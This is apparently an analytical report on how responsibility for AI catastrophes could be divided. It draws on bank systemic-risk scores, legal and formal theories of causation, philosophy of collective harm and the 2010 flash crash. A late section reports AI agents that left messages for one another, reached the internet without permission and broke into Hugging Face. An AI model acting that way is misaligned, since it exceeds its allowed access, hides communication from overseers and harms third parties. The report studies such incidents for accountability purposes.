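Drehmann and Tarashev also studied 20 large banks using balance sheets from the end of 2009. Public data showed the total each bank had lent to and borrowed from other banks, but not which banks were on the other side of those loans. So they constructed two networks that fitted the totals. One spread each bank's loans as evenly as possible, and the other concentrated them on fewer partners.

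The choice of network hardly affected the total risk, which was 4.3% of the system's size in the first network and 4.4% in the second. But Bank K's contribution rose from 0.15% to 0.25%, an increase of about two thirds. Bank F contributed roughly zero in a version without lending between banks and 0.13% in the evenly spread network. An estimate of total risk can therefore be stable while the shares of individual firms are very uncertain.

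Participation and contribution also ranked these banks differently, though less than might be expected from the invented examples. In the evenly spread network, both methods put the same three banks at the top and the same eight in the top eight. The disagreements were larger further down. Bank I's participation, for example, was 0.11%, more than double its contribution of 0.05%. A regulator who only wanted to identify the most dangerous banks could accept these differences, but they would be a problem if it had to charge every bank.

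Price-based measures have a different weakness because they rely on extreme weeks, which are rare by definition. The average institution in Adrian and Brunnermeier's sample has 736 weeks of data, so only about seven are in its worst 1%. An institution with the required minimum of 260 weeks has two or three. Researchers often calculate several measures for this reason. *Derivatives Holdings and Systemic Risk in the U.S. Banking Sector* (2022), for instance, estimates five for US banks.

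Defenders of these methods have reasonable replies. Tarashev and colleagues say a regulator can run several models and average a bank's Shapley shares, giving more weight to the models it trusts more. They also suggest sorting banks into a few broad groups rather than relying on exact estimates. Averaging would help if the models' errors were independent, but it wouldn't supply the missing data on who lent to whom. Adrian and Brunnermeier defend ΔCoVaR as a monitoring tool and consider its sensitivity to shared exposures an advantage, because many small banks with similar investments can be dangerous together. This is a good reason for a regulator to watch ΔCoVaR, though a bank could still object to being charged for holding investments similar to those of other banks.

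### The Basel scores

International regulators chose a simpler method. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets global standards for banks, identifies "global systemically important banks" by adding up observable indicators. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* describes this approach as relatively simple and more robust than the available models, and says it covers more dimensions than methods that rely on a few indicators or market prices. There are 13 indicators in five categories, and each category counts for 20% of the score:

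| Category | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures |
| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims; foreign liabilities |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms; debts to them; securities issued |
| Substitutability | Assets held for clients; payments; underwriting; trading volume |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives; hard-to-value assets; securities held for trading or sale |

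For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's figure by the total for a sample that includes the world's 75 largest banks, then multiplies by 10,000. A bank with 3% of the total scores 300 points. The Committee averages the scores within each category, giving less weight to two of the substitutability indicators, and then averages the five categories.

OKDIARIO's *Banco Santander gana más peso en la banca mundial* (2026) reports that Santander, for example, scored 493 points for cross-border activity, 178 for size and 166 for complexity. Its overall score was 208, so the other two categories must have averaged about 100. A score from 130 to 229 puts a bank in the lowest of five groups, or buckets, so Santander must hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets, which count risky loans more heavily than safe ones.

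The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, first named such banks in 2011, as the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) recounts. It published the latest list on 25 November 2026. The scores below come from the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, and the names from Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026):

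| Score | Additional capital | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 330–429 | 2% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 130–229 | 1% | 16 others, including Deutsche Bank, ING, MUFG and Santander |

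Only two of the 29 banks changed buckets. BNP Paribas's capital buffer rose from 1.5% to 2%, and MUFG's fell from 1.5% to 1%. The new requirements apply from January 2028. The Federal Reserve, however, sets the buffers for American banks (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*). Regulators try to keep the top bucket empty by setting its requirement high enough to deter banks from growing into it.

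The buckets are consistent with the Shapley result about size. If a bank with a score of 200 doubles everything it does while the others stay roughly the same, its score rises to about 400 and its additional capital requirement rises from 1% to 2%. Since its assets have also doubled, it needs four times as much additional capital.

The Basel Committee's score deliberately measures how much harm a bank's failure would do and leaves out how likely the failure is, so it is not an estimate of risk. The largest of Drehmann and Tarashev's 20 banks would score highly for size, but in their model without lending between banks it ranked only 14th by contribution, largely because it was unlikely to default.

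The scores also measure each bank relative to the rest of the sample. Between the end of 2013 and the end of 2024, the sampled banks' total exposures grew from €66 trillion to €112 trillion. A bank that grew by the same 69% would have kept the same size score. The method can therefore identify the most important banks without showing that the whole system has become more dangerous.

The weights are a convention too. In 2013 the Committee found that substitutability was affecting some banks' scores more than it had intended, so it capped that category at 500 points. Banks can also try to lower their scores by shrinking temporarily before the reporting date. The Financial Services Forum, an association of the largest US banks, describes in its response the Committee's proposal to counter this "window dressing" by using averages instead of year-end values for most indicators. Three other industry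 groups, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, asked for less frequent averaging to keep costs down, and for evidence that each indicator needed the change.

### What could work for AI

The price-based measures are poorly suited to AI. Some frontier developers are part of much larger companies, whose share prices depend heavily on other businesses. Even a perfectly accurate share price would measure losses to investors, not to the public. An AI developer could also create the most risk when business is excellent and its agents are widely used, whereas a bank usually becomes dangerous when it is losing money.

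AI regulators also have no past AI catastrophe to learn from, whereas Adrian and Brunnermeier's data cover six recessions and several financial crises. An AI regulator could collect data on smaller incidents, such as outages, security breaches and clashes between agents, and look at which developers' systems tend to fail together. That would be worth doing, but nobody knows whether small failures predict catastrophic ones.

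AI harms lack a common unit as well. Bank losses are in euros or dollars, while an AI catastrophe might involve deaths, destroyed infrastructure or a loss of human control. Basel scores partly avoid this problem by turning every indicator into a share of a total. A similar score for AI could include the following indicators, which are proposals and not existing rules:

| Proposed indicator | What the developer would report | Main weakness |
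|---|---|---|
| Compute | Its share of the computing capacity that frontier developers use | A more efficient developer can build an equally dangerous model with less |
| Deployed agents | Its share of active agents, and of exchanges between different developers' agents | There is no standard way to count an agent |
| Critical services | The share of hospitals, payment networks and power companies that depend on its models | Many customers buy through other firms, so the developer may not know who they are |
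| Substitutability | How long those services would need to switch to another developer's model | The replacement may have the same flaw |

The choice of indicator would decide whether a regulator noticed a company like Developer C. Suppose C runs 5% of all agents but handles 45% of the exchanges between different companies' agents. A regulator would overlook C's role as the industry's clearing house if it counted agents instead of exchanges.

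Substitutability would be harder to interpret for AI than for banks. A regulator preparing for outages should worry most about the developer that is hardest to replace. But when developers are racing each other, easy replacement adds to the problem, because restricting one developer does little to reduce the risk if others can take its place.

Relative scores would be especially misleading in an industry that grows so fast. If five identical developers each ran ten times as many agents as the year before, each would still have 20% of the total. A regulator would need absolute figures as well as shares, and probably thresholds for the whole industry. The Basel cut-off of 130 points wouldn't help either, because it corresponds to 1.3% of the total and almost any frontier developer would exceed it.

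These indicators would work best for harm that grows with deployment, such as the failure of a widely used model or a flood of requests from interacting agents. They would be much less informative about a powerful model that a developer uses only internally. Even a very dangerous model of this kind would add to the developer's share of compute but have no outside customers and no critical services depending on it.

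## Is a developer a cause if the harm would have happened without it?

Suppose the disaster in the any-one-suffices case has happened. All three developers' models were running on the software with the hidden flaw, and all three triggered the flaw in the same second. Each developer's lawyers correctly point out that the disaster would have happened without their client.

The but-for test calls conduct a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. Under this test, none of the three developers is a cause, although nobody else was involved. The test works well when every contribution is needed. If A's and B's agents cause a catastrophe by clashing, removing either developer would have prevented it, so each is a cause. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) calls the test "painfully inadequate" as a general definition, although many legal texts still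 officially endorse it. Courts have made exceptions for cases like that of the three developers.

One can also apply the but-for test to a group. If A, B and C had all stayed out, there would have been no disaster, and no smaller group could have prevented it by staying out. The three together are therefore a but-for cause. However, a regulator or judge usually has to decide about each company separately.

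### A necessary element of a sufficient set

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed an alternative in the 1980s from earlier work by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his NESS test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that actually existed. For Developer A, the test goes like this:

1. List the conditions that existed: the flaw, A's model, B's model and C's model.
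2. Find a set of them that was enough for the disaster, such as the flaw and A's model.
3. Remove A's model from that set. The flaw alone is not enough, so A's model was necessary to the set and is a cause.

By the same reasoning, B and C are also causes. A isn't necessary to the larger set that also contains B's model, but the test only requires A to be necessary to one sufficient set. A fourth developer whose model never ran on the affected software isn't necessary to any sufficient set, so the test doesn't count every developer in the industry as a cause.

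Porter and colleagues recommend the NESS test for deciding who is causally responsible when AI does harm. They add that the test may need supplementing when two events have a hidden common cause. If a faulty dataset makes A's model fail on Monday and C's on Tuesday, an investigator could mistake Monday's failure for a cause of Tuesday's.

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, objects that the test depends on the word "sufficient", which nobody has properly defined. In one example, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking seem to be a set of conditions sufficient for her death, which would make Claire a cause. Wright answers that the poison kills only if Pamela is still alive when it takes effect, and she was not. Halpern replies that Pamela dies either way, so adding this condition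 makes the set no more sufficient.

Wright can answer that he means causal sufficiency, which requires that the conditions bring about the result through a causal law, not just that the result follows from them. Beckers agrees and expresses this idea in the equations that computer scientists use for causal models, although, according to Beckers, Wright is sceptical of such formal accounts.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

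Those equations come from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who published their definition of an actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Each variable represents a relevant fact, and the equations give the effect of changing it. In the any-one-suffices case, let A, B and C be 1 if that developer's model is running and 0 if it isn't, and let D be 1 if the disaster happens and 0 if it doesn't. If we take the flaw as given, D = max(A, B, C).

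A's model is a cause if it meets these conditions:

- **It happened, and so did the disaster.** Both A and D are 1.
- **The disaster depends on it in some possible situation.** If B and C are 0, D is 1 with A's model running and 0 without it.
- **It is enough in that situation.** With A at 1, the disaster must still happen when one changes only some of the other variables, or returns the steps between A and D to their actual values. It does, because A's model is enough whatever B and C do.
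- **Nothing in it is superfluous.** "A's model was running and its chief executive sneezed" would fail.

A meets all four, and so do B and C.

The third condition matters when one developer's model causes the harm before the others would have. Suppose A's model set off the flaw a minute before B's and C's would have. The equations now need a variable for each model that records whether it actually set off the flaw. Its value is 1 for A and 0 for B and C. To test whether B is a cause, one switches off A and C, but must also check what happens if B's variable keeps its actual value of 0. In that case no disaster occurs even though B's model is running, so B is not a cause. In Halpern's example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks it, so Billy's throw is not a cause, although it would have broken the bottle a moment later. Investigators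 of an AI disaster would need accurate timestamps from several companies to tell whether one model set off the flaw before the others would have.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) tightened the definition so that one may hold other variables only at the values they actually had. B's and C's models were running, so one may no longer switch them off to test A's. The three models together are then the cause of the simultaneous disaster, and A's model is only part of that cause. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to such parts, so A would gain little from the change. The legal and mathematical approaches are also closer than the disagreements between their proponents suggest. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) gives conditions under which a definition based on NESS is equivalent to the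 Halpern-Pearl one, and these conditions hold in all the examples that Halpern and Pearl had considered.

The result still depends on the choice of variables. In a pollution case that Halpern takes from Wright, one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, and 14 units are enough to cause injury. If the larger polluter can only discharge 15 units or none, the smaller polluter is not a cause, because its 13 units never determine whether the injury occurs. If the larger one could have discharged 4, the smaller one is a cause, because its 13 units would then have raised the total from 4 to 17. If the units were millions of AI agents on an overloaded network, whether the smaller developer is a cause would depend on whether its rival could have run fewer agents or only switched its service off. Halpern considers it an advantage that the definition makes such assumptions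 explicit, though each company's expert witnesses could disagree about them.

### Degrees of responsibility

A party either is or isn't a cause, but some causes are closer to being decisive than others. Chockler and Halpern define a degree of responsibility in *Responsibility and Blame* as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the party decisive. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six supporters is decisive and has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people must change their votes before any one vote is decisive, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

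Here are the degrees for some AI disasters:

| What happened | k | Each developer's degree | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models fail, and one failure is enough | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Three models fail, and two failures are enough | 1 | 1/2 | 1½ |
| Three models fail, and all three failures are needed | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Five developers cause 30 units of disruption each, and society can tolerate 100 | 1 | 1/2 | 2½ |

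In the first row, A's failure is decisive only if B's and C's models both work properly. In the second, it is decisive if just B's model works, because the failures of A and C are then just enough to cause the harm. In general, if n developers fail and m failures are enough, each of them has a degree of 1/(n − m + 1).

The degrees need not sum to one because they measure how close each party came to being decisive, and several parties can be equally close. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. A court that used the degrees to divide compensation would collect 150% of the loss in the second row. Shapley shares would always sum to 100%, but each would be one third in all of the first three rows, so they would not show whether a developer could have prevented the disaster alone.

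The simple formula also ignores size. If one voter controls 1,000 votes and may split them, and another controls only one, the small voter still has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 when both support the winner. A start-up with a handful of customers could have the same degree as a market leader whose failures did nearly all the damage. Halpern suggests counting how many different changes would make a party decisive, or weighting the variables, though someone then has to choose the weights.

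People seem to assign responsibility somewhat as Chockler and Halpern's measure does. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. The measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility better than either a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far off each player's count was. Halpern cites later work suggesting that people also consider how many ways someone could become decisive. These findings support the measure as a description of people's judgments, but they don't show that those judgments are fair.

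### What the developer knew

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's blame as the degree of responsibility it should expect to have, given its beliefs before it acts. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but nobody knows which, that marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But if each thinks the live bullets are equally likely to be in any of the rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

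Suppose Developer A believes before launch that there is a 10% chance of the hidden flaw, and is certain that B and C will launch too. Its degree of blame is 10% × 1/3, or about 3%. If it had expected to be the only developer to launch, its degree of blame would have been 10%. A developer can therefore cut its blame by two thirds just by believing that two rivals will launch too, which is worrying because AI developers often predict that their rivals will be reckless.

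One can judge a developer by what it should have believed rather than what it did believe. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is zero given his actual beliefs, but high given the beliefs he would have had if he had read the literature and taken the patient's blood pressure. A developer that skipped a standard safety test would be in a similar position. But this approach doesn't help if the developer's prediction about its rivals was reasonable.

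Beliefs also change after the harm. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a farmer's insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Once the neighbour is ill, there is a one-in-three chance that the spraying made the difference, so the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3. The same reasoning can turn an estimate of marginal risk into a probability of causation. In the joint-failure case, the last-in contributions of A, B and C are 7, 7 and 4 of the 10 percentage points. After a catastrophe, the chance that it would not have happened without a given developer is therefore 70% for A, 70% for B and 40% for C, provided no developer's presence ever prevents a catastrophe. These probabilities sum to 180%, so they can't serve as shares.

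Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that the formula leaves out intentions and available alternatives, so a high degree of blame does not by itself show that a developer is morally at fault.

### Blame for what a group could have prevented

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) begins with a case in which a hundred fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if ten or more of them overfish. Each correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so each overfishes too, and the fish die. No fisherman could have changed the outcome alone, so a formula based on each person's own effect gives each of them close to zero blame, although as a group they are clearly to blame.

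Friedenberg and Halpern therefore ask what the group could have achieved by coordinating, and at what cost:

group blame = reduction in the probability of harm × (N − additional cost) ÷ N

The parameter N sets how much weight cost has. If the fishermen share no language, coordination is so hard that their group blame is close to zero. If they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing, their group blame is high. Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blame among its members using the Shapley value.

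In the any-one-suffices case, suppose the three developers could have reduced the risk from 10% to 1% by searching for the flaw together, at a cost of one fifth of N. The group's blame is then 9% × 0.8 = 7.2%, or 2.4% for each developer if they are alike. None of them can escape this blame by pointing out that the other two would have gone ahead. They could still argue that coordination was costly, because rivals may distrust each other or fear breaking competition law.

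A voting example shows how much a group member's blame depends on her situation. A bill needs four votes from a committee of seven, and five members vote against it. One of the five believes that each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes, that members could have put pressure on one another, and that changing her vote would have required a large sacrifice. Given these beliefs, the group's blame is 0.39 and hers is 0.073. If the sacrifice had been a quarter as large, her blame would be 0.12. If she had voted yes, her blame would still be 0.022, because she could have done more to persuade the others. A developer that takes every precaution but never presses its rivals to do the same is in a similar position.

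Anyone using the method has to estimate what every group of developers could have achieved and at what cost, and to choose N. The method also assumes that all of the group's blame can be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern cite an argument from Cooper (1968) that it sometimes can't, just as nobody can say how much of a stew's flavour comes from each ingredient.

### When decisions follow one another

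Developers rarely act at exactly the same time. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study teams of agents that make a series of decisions, and divide blame for the team's loss, which is the gap between its actual result and the best possible one. In one experiment, four agents all behaved wrongly at every step. When any one of them could have fixed the problem alone, a method based on each agent's own effect assigned the whole loss to each agent, so the total blame was four times the loss. When at least two agents had to change to fix the problem, the same method assigned no blame. The Shapley value divided exactly the whole loss among the agents in both versions.

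But they also proved that the Shapley value can't guarantee that an agent never gets more blame for behaviour that improves the team's result, because no method that satisfies three of its axioms (efficiency, symmetry and null player) can do so. In a simulation where one agent could override another's mistakes for a penalty, the overriding agent's blame was not lowest when it correctly predicted its partner's behaviour and responded optimally. If regulators charged developers by Shapley shares, a developer could sometimes pay more because it had behaved better.

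Triantafyllou and colleagues also tested what happens when nobody knows exactly how the agents behave. Using a best guess typically led to too much blame for an agent. A cautious version never did, but it left more of the loss unassigned as uncertainty grew. The choice between blaming a developer too much and leaving some of the loss unassigned would be hard to avoid after an AI disaster, because outsiders would have to reconstruct several companies' decisions from incomplete records.

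*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) describes an assassin who has two chances to poison a victim's water and uses the first. Under a standard version of the Chockler-Halpern measure, his degree of responsibility is 1 if he would not have tried again after missing the first chance. If he would have tried again, it is only 1/2, because preventing the death would require changing two of his decisions. The more determined assassin therefore counts as less responsible. Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by not counting an agent's own backup plans in its favour. Under their correction, a developer could not reduce its responsibility by showing that it would have released the dangerous model next month anyway.

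They also object to how the Halpern-Pearl definition treats people who respond to each other. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine instead. Under the definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water. The definition could likewise count a developer as a cause if securing its product drives attackers to a rival's. In simulated card games, correcting for such problems changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50% to 112%, depending on the method.

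All these calculations assume a complete causal model. Even with full data on what happened, different models can fit the data equally well but give different predictions of what would have happened otherwise. The number of combinations also grows quickly, so *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a search algorithm to find the actual causes.

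### "Someone else would have built it"

A developer that says the harm would have happened without it can mean that its rivals had already released equally dangerous models, or that a rival would have released one if the developer had not. Its last-in contribution is zero in both cases, but the theories of causation treat them differently. If A, B and C all set off the disaster, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. If only A released a model and B was waiting to replace it, Chockler and Halpern's formula gives A a degree of 1, because B in fact stayed out and nothing about B has to change for the disaster to depend on A. The version that Triantafyllou and colleagues use counts B's likely response as a further change and gives A 1/2. The developer is therefore still a cause in both cases, and its defence is weaker if a rival only would have acted than if one did.

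The claim that the harm would have happened anyway might still work as a moral argument. If nothing would have been better without the developer, it is hard to explain what the developer did wrong.

Derek Parfit's best-known answer uses the case of the harmless torturers in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice, and together they cause agony. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. The relevant set is the acts of the smallest group that could have prevented the harm if all its members had acted differently. In the any-one-suffices case, that group is A, B and C, so each acts wrongly if it knows enough about the danger.

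Parfit's principle is a better reply to "everyone else was doing it" than to "someone else would have done it", as the case of the waiting rival shows. If B never released anything, A and B did not harm anybody together, and for B, acting differently would have meant joining in. The natural description is surely that A alone did the harm, but A could not have prevented it by acting differently.

Shelly Kagan argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that the expected effect of the individual act is what matters. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25. Most purchases make no difference to how many chickens die, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. The expected effect of buying a chicken is therefore one dead chicken. Similarly, a developer with a 1% chance of tipping the world into a disaster that kills a million people has an expected effect of 10,000 deaths, even though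 it will probably make no difference.

On this view, the strength of the excuse depends on the evidence that the harm would have happened anyway. If there is a 90% chance that a rival would have caused the same disaster, the developer's expected effect is still 10% of the harm. It is larger if the rival would have needed another year, since people could have found the flaw in that time. But if replacement is immediate and certain, the expected effect is zero and the excuse succeeds completely. The same would be true of A, B and C if each knew that the others' models were already running. Kagan's argument is therefore least useful for holding developers responsible in the clearest cases of overdetermination.

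Kagan also argues that cases like the harmless torturers must contain triggers, because at some point one more press has to change how much pain the victims would report. Julia Nefsky rejects this in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), arguing that the boundary between "no worse" and "worse" may be vague. There may then be no single press that crosses it, and the expected effect of each press could be zero. This objection matters most for gradual disempowerment. As companies automate one department after another, nobody can identify the point at which people lose control of their institutions, and there may not be one.

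Nefsky's later paper *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) suggests why such acts still matter. An act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, as long as the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. Nefsky mainly discusses good outcomes, but the idea extends to harm. Each company that joins a dangerous race helps it along while it is still uncertain whether enough will join, but another participant is superfluous once the harm is inevitable. The excuse that the harm would have happened anyway is therefore weakest early in a race, when developers also have the least evidence for it.

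Friedenberg and Halpern trace the phrase "the problem of many hands" to Dennis Thompson's 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. The problem is that so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Porter and colleagues regard AI as an especially bad case. Thompson held that an official is still personally responsible for an outcome if he or she was a cause of it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. On those criteria, it doesn't matter whether someone else was willing to take the official's place, because the official's act was still a cause. A developer could plead that competition compelled it to act, but the prospect of losing market share falls far short of compulsion.

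### Evidence and fairness

Many disputes about responsibility would end if investigators had perfect records from every company and could rerun the disaster with any of the companies removed. The investigators could then find out how many failures were enough to cause it, whose model acted first, whether a rival was ready to replace developer A, and what A knew.

Other disputes would continue even with better evidence. A supporter of the but-for test and a supporter of NESS can agree on everything that happened, and everything that would have happened, and still disagree about whether to call A a cause. They disagree about how to define a cause, and when compensation depends on the definition, that choice is largely about fairness. Evidence also can't settle whether a developer should benefit from correctly predicting its rivals' recklessness, or whether a careful developer is to blame for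 not trying harder to organise the others.

The moral theories disagree only if a rival was certain to cause the same harm at the same time, which a developer will rarely know. If there is a 60% chance that a rival would have released the same dangerous model, Kagan would count 40% of the expected harm against the developer, which is more than enough to condemn the release when the harm is a catastrophe. The developer would also be responsible under Thompson's criteria.

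## Can investigators trace a failure of many AI systems to its sources?

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is one of the best-recorded failures of interacting computer systems. US exchanges log every order, and two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had the power to collect those logs. According to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), the SEC analysed price, time and volume data on over 19 billion shares, and the best bids and offers for more than 7,800 securities on each exchange, millisecond by millisecond. Investigators could reconstruct the day's trading in great detail, but they still disagreed about how much each participant had contributed to the crash.

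### Who caused the flash crash?

Bad economic news from Europe had made investors nervous all day, and by the afternoon the main share indices were down more than 4%. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 index. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time, according to the regulators' final report (quoted in Mother Jones, 2010). So if frightened traders doubled the volume, the program doubled its sales. It finished within 20 minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The indices fell another 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly.

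The final report, published in September 2010, treated this sell order as the trigger. It did not name the seller, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas asset manager. The firm had earlier said in its defence that it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day (CNNMoney, 2010). The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-Minis trade, also contested the official explanation (Fortune, 2016). Regulators themselves differed in emphasis. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) valued the contracts at over $4 billion but concluded from the same report that "there was no one culprit".

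In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a London trader. He had used a program for spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to Hedgeweek's summary of the CFTC's findings, the program ran for more than four hours on the day of the crash, and its orders represented $170 million to over $200 million, or 20–29% of the sell side of the order book. The CFTC found that Sarao had contributed to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

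Sarao's role looks minor or major depending on the measure. His orders were worth roughly a twentieth of what Waddell & Reed sold, but they made up at least a fifth of all the sell orders in the order book. He cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, eight minutes after Waddell & Reed's sale began.

Economists, some of them at the CFTC, studied a third group of suspects, the high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. Using records of individual accounts, they sorted more than 15,000 accounts into six categories. In an early version of their paper, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash, but that their responses to the selling made prices more volatile. A 2014 revision, *The Flash Crash*, concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.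 In the abstract of the later journal version, Kirilenko and colleagues stress that the traders' behaviour did not change when prices fell. These findings are compatible, but the first suggests that the traders amplified the crash, while the last suggests that they were trading as usual.

The logs record who traded what and when, but not what prices would have done if Waddell & Reed had sold more slowly, Sarao had stayed out of the market or the high-frequency traders had stopped trading. A supporter of the NESS test could count all three as causes of the crash, but dividing liability among them would require estimates of those prices.

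### Naming the faulty agent in a finished task

AI researchers have tried to automate this kind of investigation on a much smaller scale. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from the logs of 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together to answer a question. For each failure, three human experts agreed on which agent was responsible and at which step it made the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success.

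Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the same agent and step in three ways. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and gives its answer. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it sees. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. Averaged over the four test conditions, the results with the model GPT-4o were:

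| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |

The best method named the right agent about half the time, but no method found the decisive step much more often than guessing would. In the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three methods missed almost every decisive step. The human experts spent 84 hours on the labels, were unsure about 15–30% of them, and sometimes disagreed until they had discussed the case.

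These percentages probably understate what is possible now, since the newest models in the study were OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. The methods also did better on patterns than on single cases. In the one system with enough failures to compare, all three correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. That could help a regulator with thousands of small incidents to analyze, but it is less useful for investigating a single catastrophe.

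The main difference between this task and apportioning responsibility for a catastrophe would remain even with better models. In Who&When, the log is complete, the agents are known, only one acts at a time, and everyone can check whether the final answer is right. After a catastrophe, investigators would have partial records of many companies' agents acting at once, and no list of correct actions to compare them with.

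The definition of a decisive error would also be unfair between rival companies, because it assumes that once an agent's mistake is corrected, every agent that acts later behaves correctly too. Suppose that in the any-one-suffices case A's model sets off the hidden flaw, and B's and C's models do the same a minute later. Under this definition, correcting A's mistake would have prevented the disaster, so A alone is responsible. The rule is sensible for an engineer deciding what to repair first, but if it were used to divide compensation, B and C would pay nothing because their models acted later.

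### A developer that did not recognise its own agents

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, both companies had detailed logs, but for several days neither knew everything that had happened. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the timeline in hours instead of the usual days. The company still could not tell which model had attacked it, and suggested either a jailbroken commercial model (one tricked into ignoring its safeguards) or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both suggestions were wrong, and five days later OpenAI (2026) stated that the attackers were its own models, including an unreleased one.

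OpenAI had received earlier warnings. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

- **Late May:** An internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who responded to a related security incident in early July did not know about the message board.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alarm about the agents, but on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
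- **11–13 July:** The agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face published its disclosure.
- **19 July:** A security alert led OpenAI to investigate.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in.

It therefore took OpenAI nine days from the start of the intrusion to recognise its own part. How it did so is disputed. OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times, cites two people who said OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's post. OpenAI replied that the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them. OpenAI's own dates fit both versions, because the alert came three days after the post.

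OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once, according to Reuters' sources, and they produce so much data that employees struggle to keep up, so the delay did not come from a lack of data. A clash between several developers' agents would be harder to trace, because each company would have no reason to search its logs until it suspected its own agents.

### One evaluator, three developers

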